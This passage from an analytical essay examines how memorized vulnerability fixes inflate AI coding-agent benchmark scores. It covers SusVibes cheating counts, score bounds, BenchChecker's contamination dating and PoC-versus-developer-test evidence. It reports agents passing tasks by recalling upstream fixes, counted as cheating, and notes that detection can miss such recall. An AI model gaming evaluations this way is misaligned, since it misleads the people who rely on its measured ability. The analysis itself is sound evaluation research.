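Suppose agent A's first edit also contains the developers' exact error message, which was in none of the files or test results it had seen. Agent A probably recalled the fix, even if it reworded the message later. Agent B built its solution gradually and shows no such sign.

The timing of the error message is better evidence of recall than the sudden 90%. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that, on a task from the Vyper compiler, Fable 5.1 spent about 90 turns reading code before it wrote any. An agent that works this way could produce most of a fix in its first edit without recalling it. A high starting share is also weak evidence when the fix is as short as the one for `django-rest-registration`.

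The model may make the later changes without trying to hide anything. The remembered code may come from a newer version of the project and fail in the older one, or a test may force a rewrite. Recall-then-diverge is common in some runs. Compagna confirmed 17 cases of cheating for Fable 5.1. Of those 17, 16 were recall and 12 were recall-then-diverge.

Endor Labs also rechecked older runs, and the security score of Cursor with Fable 5 fell from 29.1% to 25.7%. Some of its earlier findings that patches were not recalled are now less certain. In July, the reviewing model judged that a GPT-5.6 Sol patch for the web framework FastAPI was not recalled, although it contained 11 of the 15 lines in the security fix, partly because other parts of the patch differed from the upstream version. But a model could also produce such a patch by starting from a recalled fix and then diverging from it.

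### Which tasks count towards the score

Compagna reports percentage scores for three models under Claude Code, before and after removing the recalled solutions. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how many tasks they are based on.

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives the missing figures. After removal, 156 of Fable 5.1's solutions passed the functional tests, and 67 of these were also secure. Its published rates were 87.2% and 37.4%, so the total must be 179. The other models' percentages also correspond to whole numbers out of 179.

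The agents attempted 200 tasks, 21 of which are not scored. These are presumably the tasks with overly strict security tests, which Endor Labs excludes from the score but uses to detect recalled fixes. When an agent recalls the fix for one of the remaining tasks, that task stays in the total and counts as a failure.

With a total of 179, the percentages convert to these counts:

| Model | Secure, recall kept | Secure, recall removed | Secure solutions removed | Functional solutions removed |
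|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 46.4% (83) | 32.4% (58) | 25 | 33 |
| Fable 5.0 | 31.8% (57) | 19.6% (35) | 22 | 30 |
| Fable 5.1 | 41.3% (74) | 37.4% (67) | 7 | 12 |

The last column includes the solutions in the column before it. Opus 5, for example, had 33 recalled solutions that worked, of which 25 were also secure.

### Bounds on the score without recall

As explained earlier, a model's score without recall depends on how many of the recalled tasks it could have solved unaided:

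score without recall = (S + u × R) / 179

S is the number of secure solutions left after removal, and R is the number removed. The unknown u is the share of those R tasks that the model would have solved securely without recall.

Removing the recalled solutions assumes that u is 0, and keeping them assumes that u is 1. Opus 5's score without recall is therefore between 32.4% and 46.4%, so recall added between 0 and 14 percentage points to its original score. Recall added at most 12.3 points to Fable 5.0's score and 3.9 to Fable 5.1's.

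An intermediate estimate excludes every task with a recalled functional solution. For Opus 5, this removes 33 tasks, including the eight whose solutions failed the security tests, and leaves 58 secure solutions to 146 tasks (39.7%). The same calculation gives 35 of 149 (23.5%) for Fable 5.0 and 67 of 167 (40.1%) for Fable 5.1.

These estimates could be slightly low. Opus 5 had 38 confirmed cases in total, so five were either failed solutions or solutions to the 21 excluded tasks. If all five were failures among the 179, the estimate for Opus 5 would be 41.1%. The other two estimates could likewise be as high as 25.2% and 41.4%.

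Leaving out the recalled tasks gives a fair estimate only if they were about as hard as the others, and they may not have been. Recall is easier to spot in longer fixes, which are probably also harder to work out. That would make the estimates too high. But models may also recall code from popular projects more often and understand those projects better, which would make the estimates too low.

### How the ranking changes

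Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, adds a useful comparison. GPT-6 Astra had a security score of 34.1%, and Endor Labs confirmed no cheating in any of the 16 solutions it flagged, so the score is the same under every method:

| Model | Recall removed | Recalled tasks left out | Recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 37.4% | 40.1% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.1% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 32.4% | 39.7% | 46.4% |
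| Fable 5.0 | 19.6% | 23.5% | 31.8% |

Opus 5 ranks first if recalled solutions are scored as successes and third if they are scored as failures. If the tasks with recalled solutions are excluded, it is nearly tied with Fable 5.1 and well ahead of Astra.

Under the formula, Opus 5 overtakes Fable 5.1 if both models would have solved the same share of their recalled tasks unaided and that share exceeds one half. Opus 5 would overtake Astra, which had 61 secure solutions, if it had solved four of its 25 recalled tasks unaided.

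Chance could also explain some of these gaps. Each agent had one run per task. With 179 tasks, a score near 35% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the uncertainty.

The published scores also change between posts. Compagna's score for Fable 5.1 in the Astra comparison is 36.9%, one secure solution fewer than in his earlier post. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 23.5% in July to 20.1% in September, a loss of six solutions. Its confirmed cheating cases rose only from zero to one, so recall can explain at most one of the six lost solutions.

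### Would the models have solved the recalled tasks anyway?

At least one case suggests that a weaker model can solve a task that a stronger one recalled. CVE-2021-44420, a flaw in Django, let a web address ending in an extra line break get past a check. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in a pattern, much like the Django username fix described earlier. Fable 5 solved this task under both Claude Code and Cursor, and Endor Labs removed both solutions as cheating.

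GPT-5.6 Sol also solved it. Its patch had the same `\Z` but built the pattern in a different way, and its log showed it working through six test failures. The reviewing model judged this to be convergence. If that is right, the task didn't require recall, and Fable 5 might well have solved it unaided. (The later recheck of GPT-5.6 Sol's run confirmed one case of cheating, and Compagna doesn't identify the task.)

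Recall appears to have helped overall. Of Opus 5's 33 recalled functional solutions, 76% were secure, compared with 44% of its other functional solutions. For Fable 5.0, the figures were 73% and 32%. We would expect this if the remembered code contained the security check that the models would otherwise have left out.

However, the way Endor Labs detects recall could produce the same gap. Endor Labs looks for solutions that resemble the security fix or pass unusually strict security tests, and such solutions are more likely to be secure whether or not the model recalled them. These checks would often miss a model's recall of the old, vulnerable version.

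Endor Labs could get a better estimate of u from results it already has. It could count how many of the 25 tasks that Opus 5 solved securely by recall were also solved securely by models of similar ability with no sign of recall. If those models solved 10 of the 25, u would be about 0.4 and Opus 5's score without recall would be about 38%. The other models may also have recalled some fixes without being detected, which would make this estimate too high.

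### When the reviewing model is wrong

The bounds depend on the reviewing model's verdicts. If the model mistakes convergence for recall, Endor Labs removes a solution that the agent worked out for itself, but the true score is still within the bounds because the upper bound counts that solution. If the model misses a recalled solution, both bounds count it, and the true score could be below the lower bound.

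The upper bound can also be wrong. A model that recalled the vulnerable version of a feature might have written a secure one if it had never seen the original, but a score that includes recalled solutions still counts that case as a failure.

Endor Labs hasn't reported an error rate for the reviewing model, and nobody outside the company appears to have rechecked its verdicts. Human reviewers could judge a random sample of the logs without seeing the verdicts first. The sample would need to include solutions that none of the checks flagged, since the reviewing model doesn't review those.

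Missed recall is a particular concern when comparing models from different companies. Compagna observes that OpenAI's models under Codex have consistently shown less recall than Anthropic's under Claude Code. He also mentions that Codex restricts the commands an agent can run. The restriction prevents many lookups but does not affect what a model remembers.

The OpenAI models may recall fewer fixes, but they may also leave fewer traces of the ones they recall. Astra produced 1.71 million tokens of output across its run, compared with 6.24 million for Fable 5.1. If part of that difference is in comments and early drafts, there is less text in which to find a copied phrase. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could recall fixes from SWE-bench, so a count of zero on SusVibes doesn't prove that a related model has memorized no fixes.

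The number of confirmed cheating cases also depends on the agent software. Endor Labs confirmed 29 cases when Fable 5 ran under Cursor, 28 of them recall. Under Claude Code, the total for the same model was 38 in July and 40 after rechecking. The model had the same training data in both setups, so the number of confirmed cases can't directly measure how many fixes it has memorized.

### Fable 5.2

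The remaining score is a weaker measure of a model's ability when Endor Labs removes more solutions. In November 2026, the company's *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported removing 63 recalled solutions. It concluded that Fable 5.2 was no more secure than Fable 5.1, which also had a SecPass score of 36.9%.

That conclusion assumes Fable 5.2 would have failed every recalled task if it had not remembered the fix. Its score of 36.9% corresponds to 66 secure solutions out of 179. If all 63 recalled tasks were among the 179, leaving them out would give 66 of 116, or 57%. If 21 of them were among the excluded tasks, leaving out the other 42 would give 66 of 137, or 48%. Either figure is well above the roughly 40% that the same method gives for Fable 5.1. The estimate is rough because it leaves out up to a third of the tasks, but Fable 5.2 could be considerably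 better at writing secure code than its published score suggests.

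## BenchChecker and post-cutoff vulnerabilities: dating the fix against the training data

Endor Labs checks agents' patches and logs for signs that the model recalled the fix. Wu and colleagues don't use the patches, because similarity scores such as DiffBLEU can give both false positives and false negatives. Their tool, BenchChecker, estimates whether the model trained on the project, then checks whether the project still contained the fix at the training cutoff.

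Most training sets include recent project snapshots, and the method relies on this. A fix was probably in the training data if the repaired lines were still in the project at the cutoff. If the developers had rewritten those lines by then, the data may not include the fix.

Wu and colleagues compared six benchmarks with The Stack v2 and found that 62% to 79% of each benchmark's fixes were present in the dataset, with 72% for Defects4J and 79% for SWE-bench Verified. For about 3% of the Python tasks and 10% of the Java tasks, the fix had disappeared from the project itself but remained in the dataset through forks and other old copies.

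### Did the model train on the project?

BenchChecker gives the model the start of a snippet from the project and counts a hit if the model supplies the right next word. The word has to recur within the project, be rare in other projects, and be hard to guess from the code before it. In one example, `getOptions` and `enableTypeCheck` repeatedly appear together, so a prompt could end just before `enableTypeCheck`. BenchChecker uses a model with half a billion parameters to measure how hard each word is to guess, because small models memorize less.

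The target model gives many answers to each prompt, so it sometimes hits by luck. Wu and colleagues call the chance of a lucky hit P₀. The best values in their tuning were about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, which is more repetitive. If the model hits on k of n prompts, the p-value is the chance of at least k hits by luck alone:

p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

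C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i prompts out of n. Suppose a model hits on 5 of 20 prompts from a Python project. Luck alone would give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 hits with probabilities of 0.1887, 0.3282, 0.2711, 0.1414 and 0.0523. These add up to 0.9817, so the probability of five or more hits by luck (the p-value) is about 0.018, and the model probably trained on the project. With a Java project, the same five hits would give a p-value of 0.37, which is no evidence of training. The model would need eight hits for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

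The formula treats the prompts as independent, but snippets from one project often resemble each other. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicates to reduce this problem. They also give more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words, so the result is better read as a score than as an exact probability.

### Was the fix still there at the cutoff?

The second stage doesn't involve the model. BenchChecker strips comments and formatting from the developers' patch, finds the corresponding code in the project's last snapshot before the cutoff, and measures how similar the two are. This SWE-bench Verified task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, shows how small the difference can be:

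```
- cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1
+ cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = right
```

If the snapshot has the second line, it still contains the fix. Methods based on a model's token probabilities give the two versions nearly the same score, for the same reason that the negative log-likelihood of whole files was a poor guide to remembered fixes. Similarity is a safer measure here than it is for a model's patch, because it only has to show that the code is present, not where it came from.

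When similarity is inconclusive, BenchChecker puts the snapshot's version of the code into the faulty program and runs the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the snapshot contains an equivalent fix. This finds some rewritten fixes but not all. For example, BenchChecker missed a fix in the Java library Jackson after developers moved a security check into a separate class and left only a call to it in the original file.

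### How accurate is BenchChecker?

Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, using The Stack v2 as the record of what the models had trained on. That record is doubtful for StarCoder and CodeGen2, which came out in May 2023, four months before the dataset's cutoff. The results for StarCoder2 are more reliable. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchChecker flagged 97.9% of the tasks whose fixes were in the data and 9.0% of the others. On Defects4J, the rates were 74.6% and 4.6%. Its AUROC was 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.85 on Defects4J, while four methods based on token probabilities scored close to 0.5, about the same as guessing.

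These figures measure how well BenchChecker detects that a fix was in the training data, not whether the model remembered it. VulRepair's results suggested that a model can fail to reproduce even fixes from its own fine-tuning data. Wu and colleagues also found 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks with surviving fixes that the top ten leaderboard entries consistently failed. In 16 of these, the models edited the wrong place. On one Django task, the developers had changed a single line in `_get_timezone_name`, and the model rewrote a different function in another file. Wu and colleagues suggest that models apply a memorized patch in the wrong location, but this patch looks nothing like the developers', so a simpler explanation is that the model hadn't retained the fix.

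A model may also retain a fix that it fails to produce. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi²Fixer*, describe a Defects4J bug that GPT-3.5 failed to fix in five attempts at correcting itself. When they put the developers' patch among the failed ones, GPT-3.5 picked it out. They take this as a sign that recognizing a correct answer is easier than generating one. GPT-3.5 could also have remembered the patch from its training data, although a single case could easily be luck.

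### What happens to SWE-bench scores

Wu and colleagues applied BenchChecker to 159 leaderboard entries that had disclosed their models by October 2025. Of these, 123 were for SWE-bench Verified and 36 were for the 128 Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, a version of SWE-bench for several programming languages. They recalculated each score without the flagged tasks.

The largest consistent falls were on tasks classed as medium difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores of the top ten entries fell by 20% to 29% relative to the originals on tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, while most entries lost less than 10% on tasks that take under an hour. On Multi-SWE-bench, the average fall was about 40% on medium tasks and about 20% on the easiest.

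Other evidence from SWE-bench Verified suggests that models are very familiar with the projects. As described earlier, OpenAI got three models to reproduce material from individual tasks. Wu and colleagues also cite *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, which found that several leading models could often identify the faulty file without seeing the repository's structure. This shows familiarity with the project and perhaps with the bug, but a model could identify the file without having memorized the developers' fix.

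### Are the flagged tasks easier?

BenchChecker's first stage found that every closed model had trained on every project in the two benchmarks, so only the second stage separates flagged from unflagged tasks. Because most of the fixes are older than the models' cutoffs, the comparison is largely between code that developers left alone and code they later rewrote, and the two could easily differ in difficulty.

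The published counts suggest that they do. This table divides the results of one leading entry, from the company EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet, by whether BenchChecker flagged the task:

| Estimated time for a developer | Solved, flagged tasks | Solved, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 125 of 137 (91%) | 50 of 57 (88%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 128 of 170 (75%) | 66 of 91 (73%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8 of 17 (47%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
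| Over 4 hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 262 of 326 (80%) | 122 of 174 (70%) |

Tasks that take one to four hours make up 14% of the unflagged tasks but only 5% of the flagged ones. Removing the flagged tasks lowers the entry's score from 76.8% to 70.1%, partly because the remaining tasks are harder. If the unflagged tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the full set, the score would be about 73.9%, so more than half of the drop comes from the change in difficulty.

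The gap on tasks of one to four hours remains, but it is based on only 42 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 23-point difference runs from about −6 to 52 points. All ten top entries show the same pattern, but they were tested on the same tasks and seven of them used Claude 4 models, so they add little independent evidence.

Tasks with the same time estimate can also differ in how many edits they need. BenchChecker's similarity check requires every part of a patch to pass. If each part independently had a 90% chance of passing, a patch with one part would pass 90% of the time and a patch with five parts only 59% of the time. Unflagged tasks are therefore likely to need more edits, and models do worse when a fix covers several files. Of the 25 unflagged tasks that the top entries consistently failed, 15 needed changes to more than one file, compared with 12 of the 61 that they consistently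 solved.

A model whose training cutoff came before all the fixes would be a useful control. It couldn't have learned the fixes from training, so if it also did better on the flagged tasks, those tasks must be easier.

### Why newer models seem less affected

Removing the flagged tasks from the full SWE-bench Verified set cut GPT-4's (March 2023) score by a relative 42.5%, but cut the score of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed (May 2025) by only 5.2%, the smallest drop for any 2025 model. Scores fell by 14.7% for Claude 3.7 and 10.3% for GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) dropped 37.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalize better, but the gap between GPT-4 and the other 2025 models is smaller than the gap between GPT-4 and Doubao-Seed.

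The decline also looks steeper in relative terms, because a small score can shrink by a large proportion. GPT-4 solved 26% of the flagged tasks and 13% of the others, while Doubao-Seed solved 81% and 75%. The odds of solving a task (solved tasks per unsolved task) were 2.4 times as high on flagged tasks as on the others for GPT-4, 1.4 times for Doubao-Seed and 1.6 times for GPT-5. By this measure the effect still shrinks, but much less than a fall from 42.5% to 5.2% suggests.

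BenchChecker may also miss more fixes in newer models' training data. It left 128 tasks unflagged for Claude 3 and 174 for Claude 4, although the fixes are the same. By the later cutoff, developers had rewritten more of the repaired code. A company that kept older snapshots, or trained on commit histories as ByteDance did for Seed-Coder, could still have included the original fixes. If so, Claude 4's unflagged group contains more fixes that the model had seen, which would narrow the gap even if the model relied on recall just as much.

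For models trained on full commit histories, Wu and colleagues suggest the cautious rule of excluding every task from a project that the model trained on. That would leave no tasks in these two benchmarks.

### Vulnerabilities fixed after the cutoff

If developers fixed a vulnerability after the model's training cutoff, evaluators don't have to determine whether the fix remained in the training data. The main difficulty is finding enough of these vulnerabilities.

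*Well Begun is Half Done* tested LoopRepair on five new vulnerabilities from the ARVO collection. All five are in Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, whereas the main evaluation used 40 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Any difference between the two results could come from the language or the project. With five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is at least 52 percentage points wide. The test counted plausible patches, but only 15 of LoopRepair's 27 plausible patches in the main evaluation were correct.

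Hu and colleagues have larger samples. Using GPT-3.5, Multi²Fixer repaired 24 of the 79 vulnerabilities in Vul4J. It also repaired 11 of 65 SEC-bench tasks and 19 of 120 PatchEval tasks, all of which need edits in several places. The PatchEval tasks suit a comparison by date because their CVEs run from 2015 to 2025 and GPT-3.5's training data ended by October 2021. But 19 repairs are too few for a precise comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that the system repaired 12 of 60 tasks from before the cutoff and 7 of 60 from after it. The difference would be eight percentage points, with a confidence interval from −5 to 21.

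Wu and colleagues also cite two security benchmarks, CyberGym and BountyBench, as reporting limited cutoff effects on writing PoCs and on finding and patching vulnerabilities. The weight such results deserve depends on the number of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, a study needs about 95 old and 95 new vulnerabilities, and for a fall from 60% to 50% it needs about 385 of each. The comparisons described earlier had far fewer, with 44 new Defects4J-style bugs and 15 new SEC-bench vulnerabilities.

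New vulnerabilities may also be harder or easier than old ones. Comparing two models on both sets would help separate that difference from recall. Suppose an older model solves 50% of the old tasks and 40% of the new ones, and a newer model, whose training data could include both sets of fixes, solves 60% and 58% (invented figures). The newer model's lead grows from 10 points on the old tasks to 18 on the new ones, whose fixes only it could have seen. The extra eight points could come from recall, or the newer model might be better at the kind of bug in the new set.

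The date of the fix matters more than the date of the repository. Wu and colleagues ran BenchChecker's first stage on 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023, for three models with cutoffs around or before then. It flagged 68 to 82 of them per model, whereas about 29 would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Some new repositories contain old code. One repository flagged for all three models collects several Java teaching projects, and similar material had been on GitHub since 2018. A vulnerability in such a repository could be new to the benchmark even though its fix had been public for years.

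### Patches that stop the PoC but fail the developers' tests

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* offers a different argument against recall as the main explanation for high scores. The study uses 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug has a PoC, the project's existing tests, and the tests developers added with their fix, and the upstream patch passes all of them.

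A bug in PHP shows what the added tests can detect. The function `range()` builds a list between two values, and calling it with a number and an empty array crashed PHP. The developers corrected the check that decides how to treat mixed inputs. An alternative patch rejects any mixed input with an error. Both patches stop the PoC and pass PHP's existing tests, but only the developers' patch still allows `range(9.9, '0')`, which is a valid call.

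The study ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs with the same agent software:

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the developers' tests | Stopped the PoC only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 |

If the models had mostly recalled the upstream fixes, their patches should usually have passed the developers' tests as well. But 33 of Opus 4.7's patches, a third of those that stopped the PoC, failed these tests, so they can't be faithful copies of the upstream fixes.

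The argument is strongest for C and C++. Sonnet 4.0 stopped the PoC on 23 of the 25 bugs in those languages, but only nine of its patches passed the developers' tests. Faithful recall can explain at most nine of the 23, so it can't be the main cause of that score. The limit is higher across all three models and all languages. Opus 4.7 could in principle have recalled up to 68 of its 101 successful patches, so the failed tests alone don't rule out recall as the main cause of its successes.

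A second result counts against recall. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.0 readable source code for the PoCs of the 62 Go bugs, the number of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The PoC could have triggered recall of some fixes, but most of the additional successes weren't faithful copies.

The limits apply only to faithful recall. A model can remember part of a fix and get the rest wrong, as GPT-5.2 did when it put the Django username check in the wrong position. Such a patch might stop the PoC but fail the developers' tests. Passing those tests doesn't prove recall, since a model that understands what `range()` should do could preserve its behaviour without having seen the fix.

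The argument depends on correct scoring. On one task from Fiber, a Go web framework, the agent fixed the bug but also edited the same test that the developers had changed, so the evaluator couldn't apply the developers' version and recorded a failure. A model that recalled an upstream commit along with its tests could easily cause the same conflict, and its recalled fix would count as evidence against recall. The researchers now restore the original test files before applying the developers' tests.

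### Recall under stricter tests

Stricter tests can increase the share of recalled patches among those that pass. Suppose 100 of a model's patches stop the PoC, and 20 of these are faithful copies of the upstream fix. If the developers' tests accept all 20 copies and 47 of the other 80 patches, the share of recalled patches rises from 20% to 30%. The tests accept 67 of the 100 patches in this example, which is about the proportion for Opus 4.7.

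Recall may also raise the stricter score more than the PoC score, as suggested earlier for PatchBench. If the model in this example had not memorized those 20 fixes, it might still have stopped every PoC, perhaps by adding a check near the crash. But if its patches then passed the developers' tests as often as on the other tasks (59%), only about 12 of the 20 would have passed. In that case, recall would have added about eight successes to the stricter score and none to the PoC score.

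This advantage is probably largest with tests from the upstream commit. Other strict checks depend less on the developers' choices. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) tests repairs to software that lets several parties compute a result without revealing their private data to each other. Its checks compare the output with an ordinary unencrypted calculation and scan the code for unsafe operations, such as revealing a secret value inside a loop. They rejected up to 40% of the patches that had passed the functional tests, and the best model's score fell from 22.9% to 17.1% of 205 tasks. Matching the developers' design would not by itself help a recalled fix pass these checks, because the fix would also have to be safe and accurate.

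Applying BenchChecker's second stage to the 112 historical bugs would test how much recall contributes. If it contributes a lot, patches that stop the PoC should pass the developers' tests more often when the upstream fix was still in the project at the cutoff. The comparison would have to control for bug difficulty. With only 101 patches from Opus 4.7, the gap would need to be about 26 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected.
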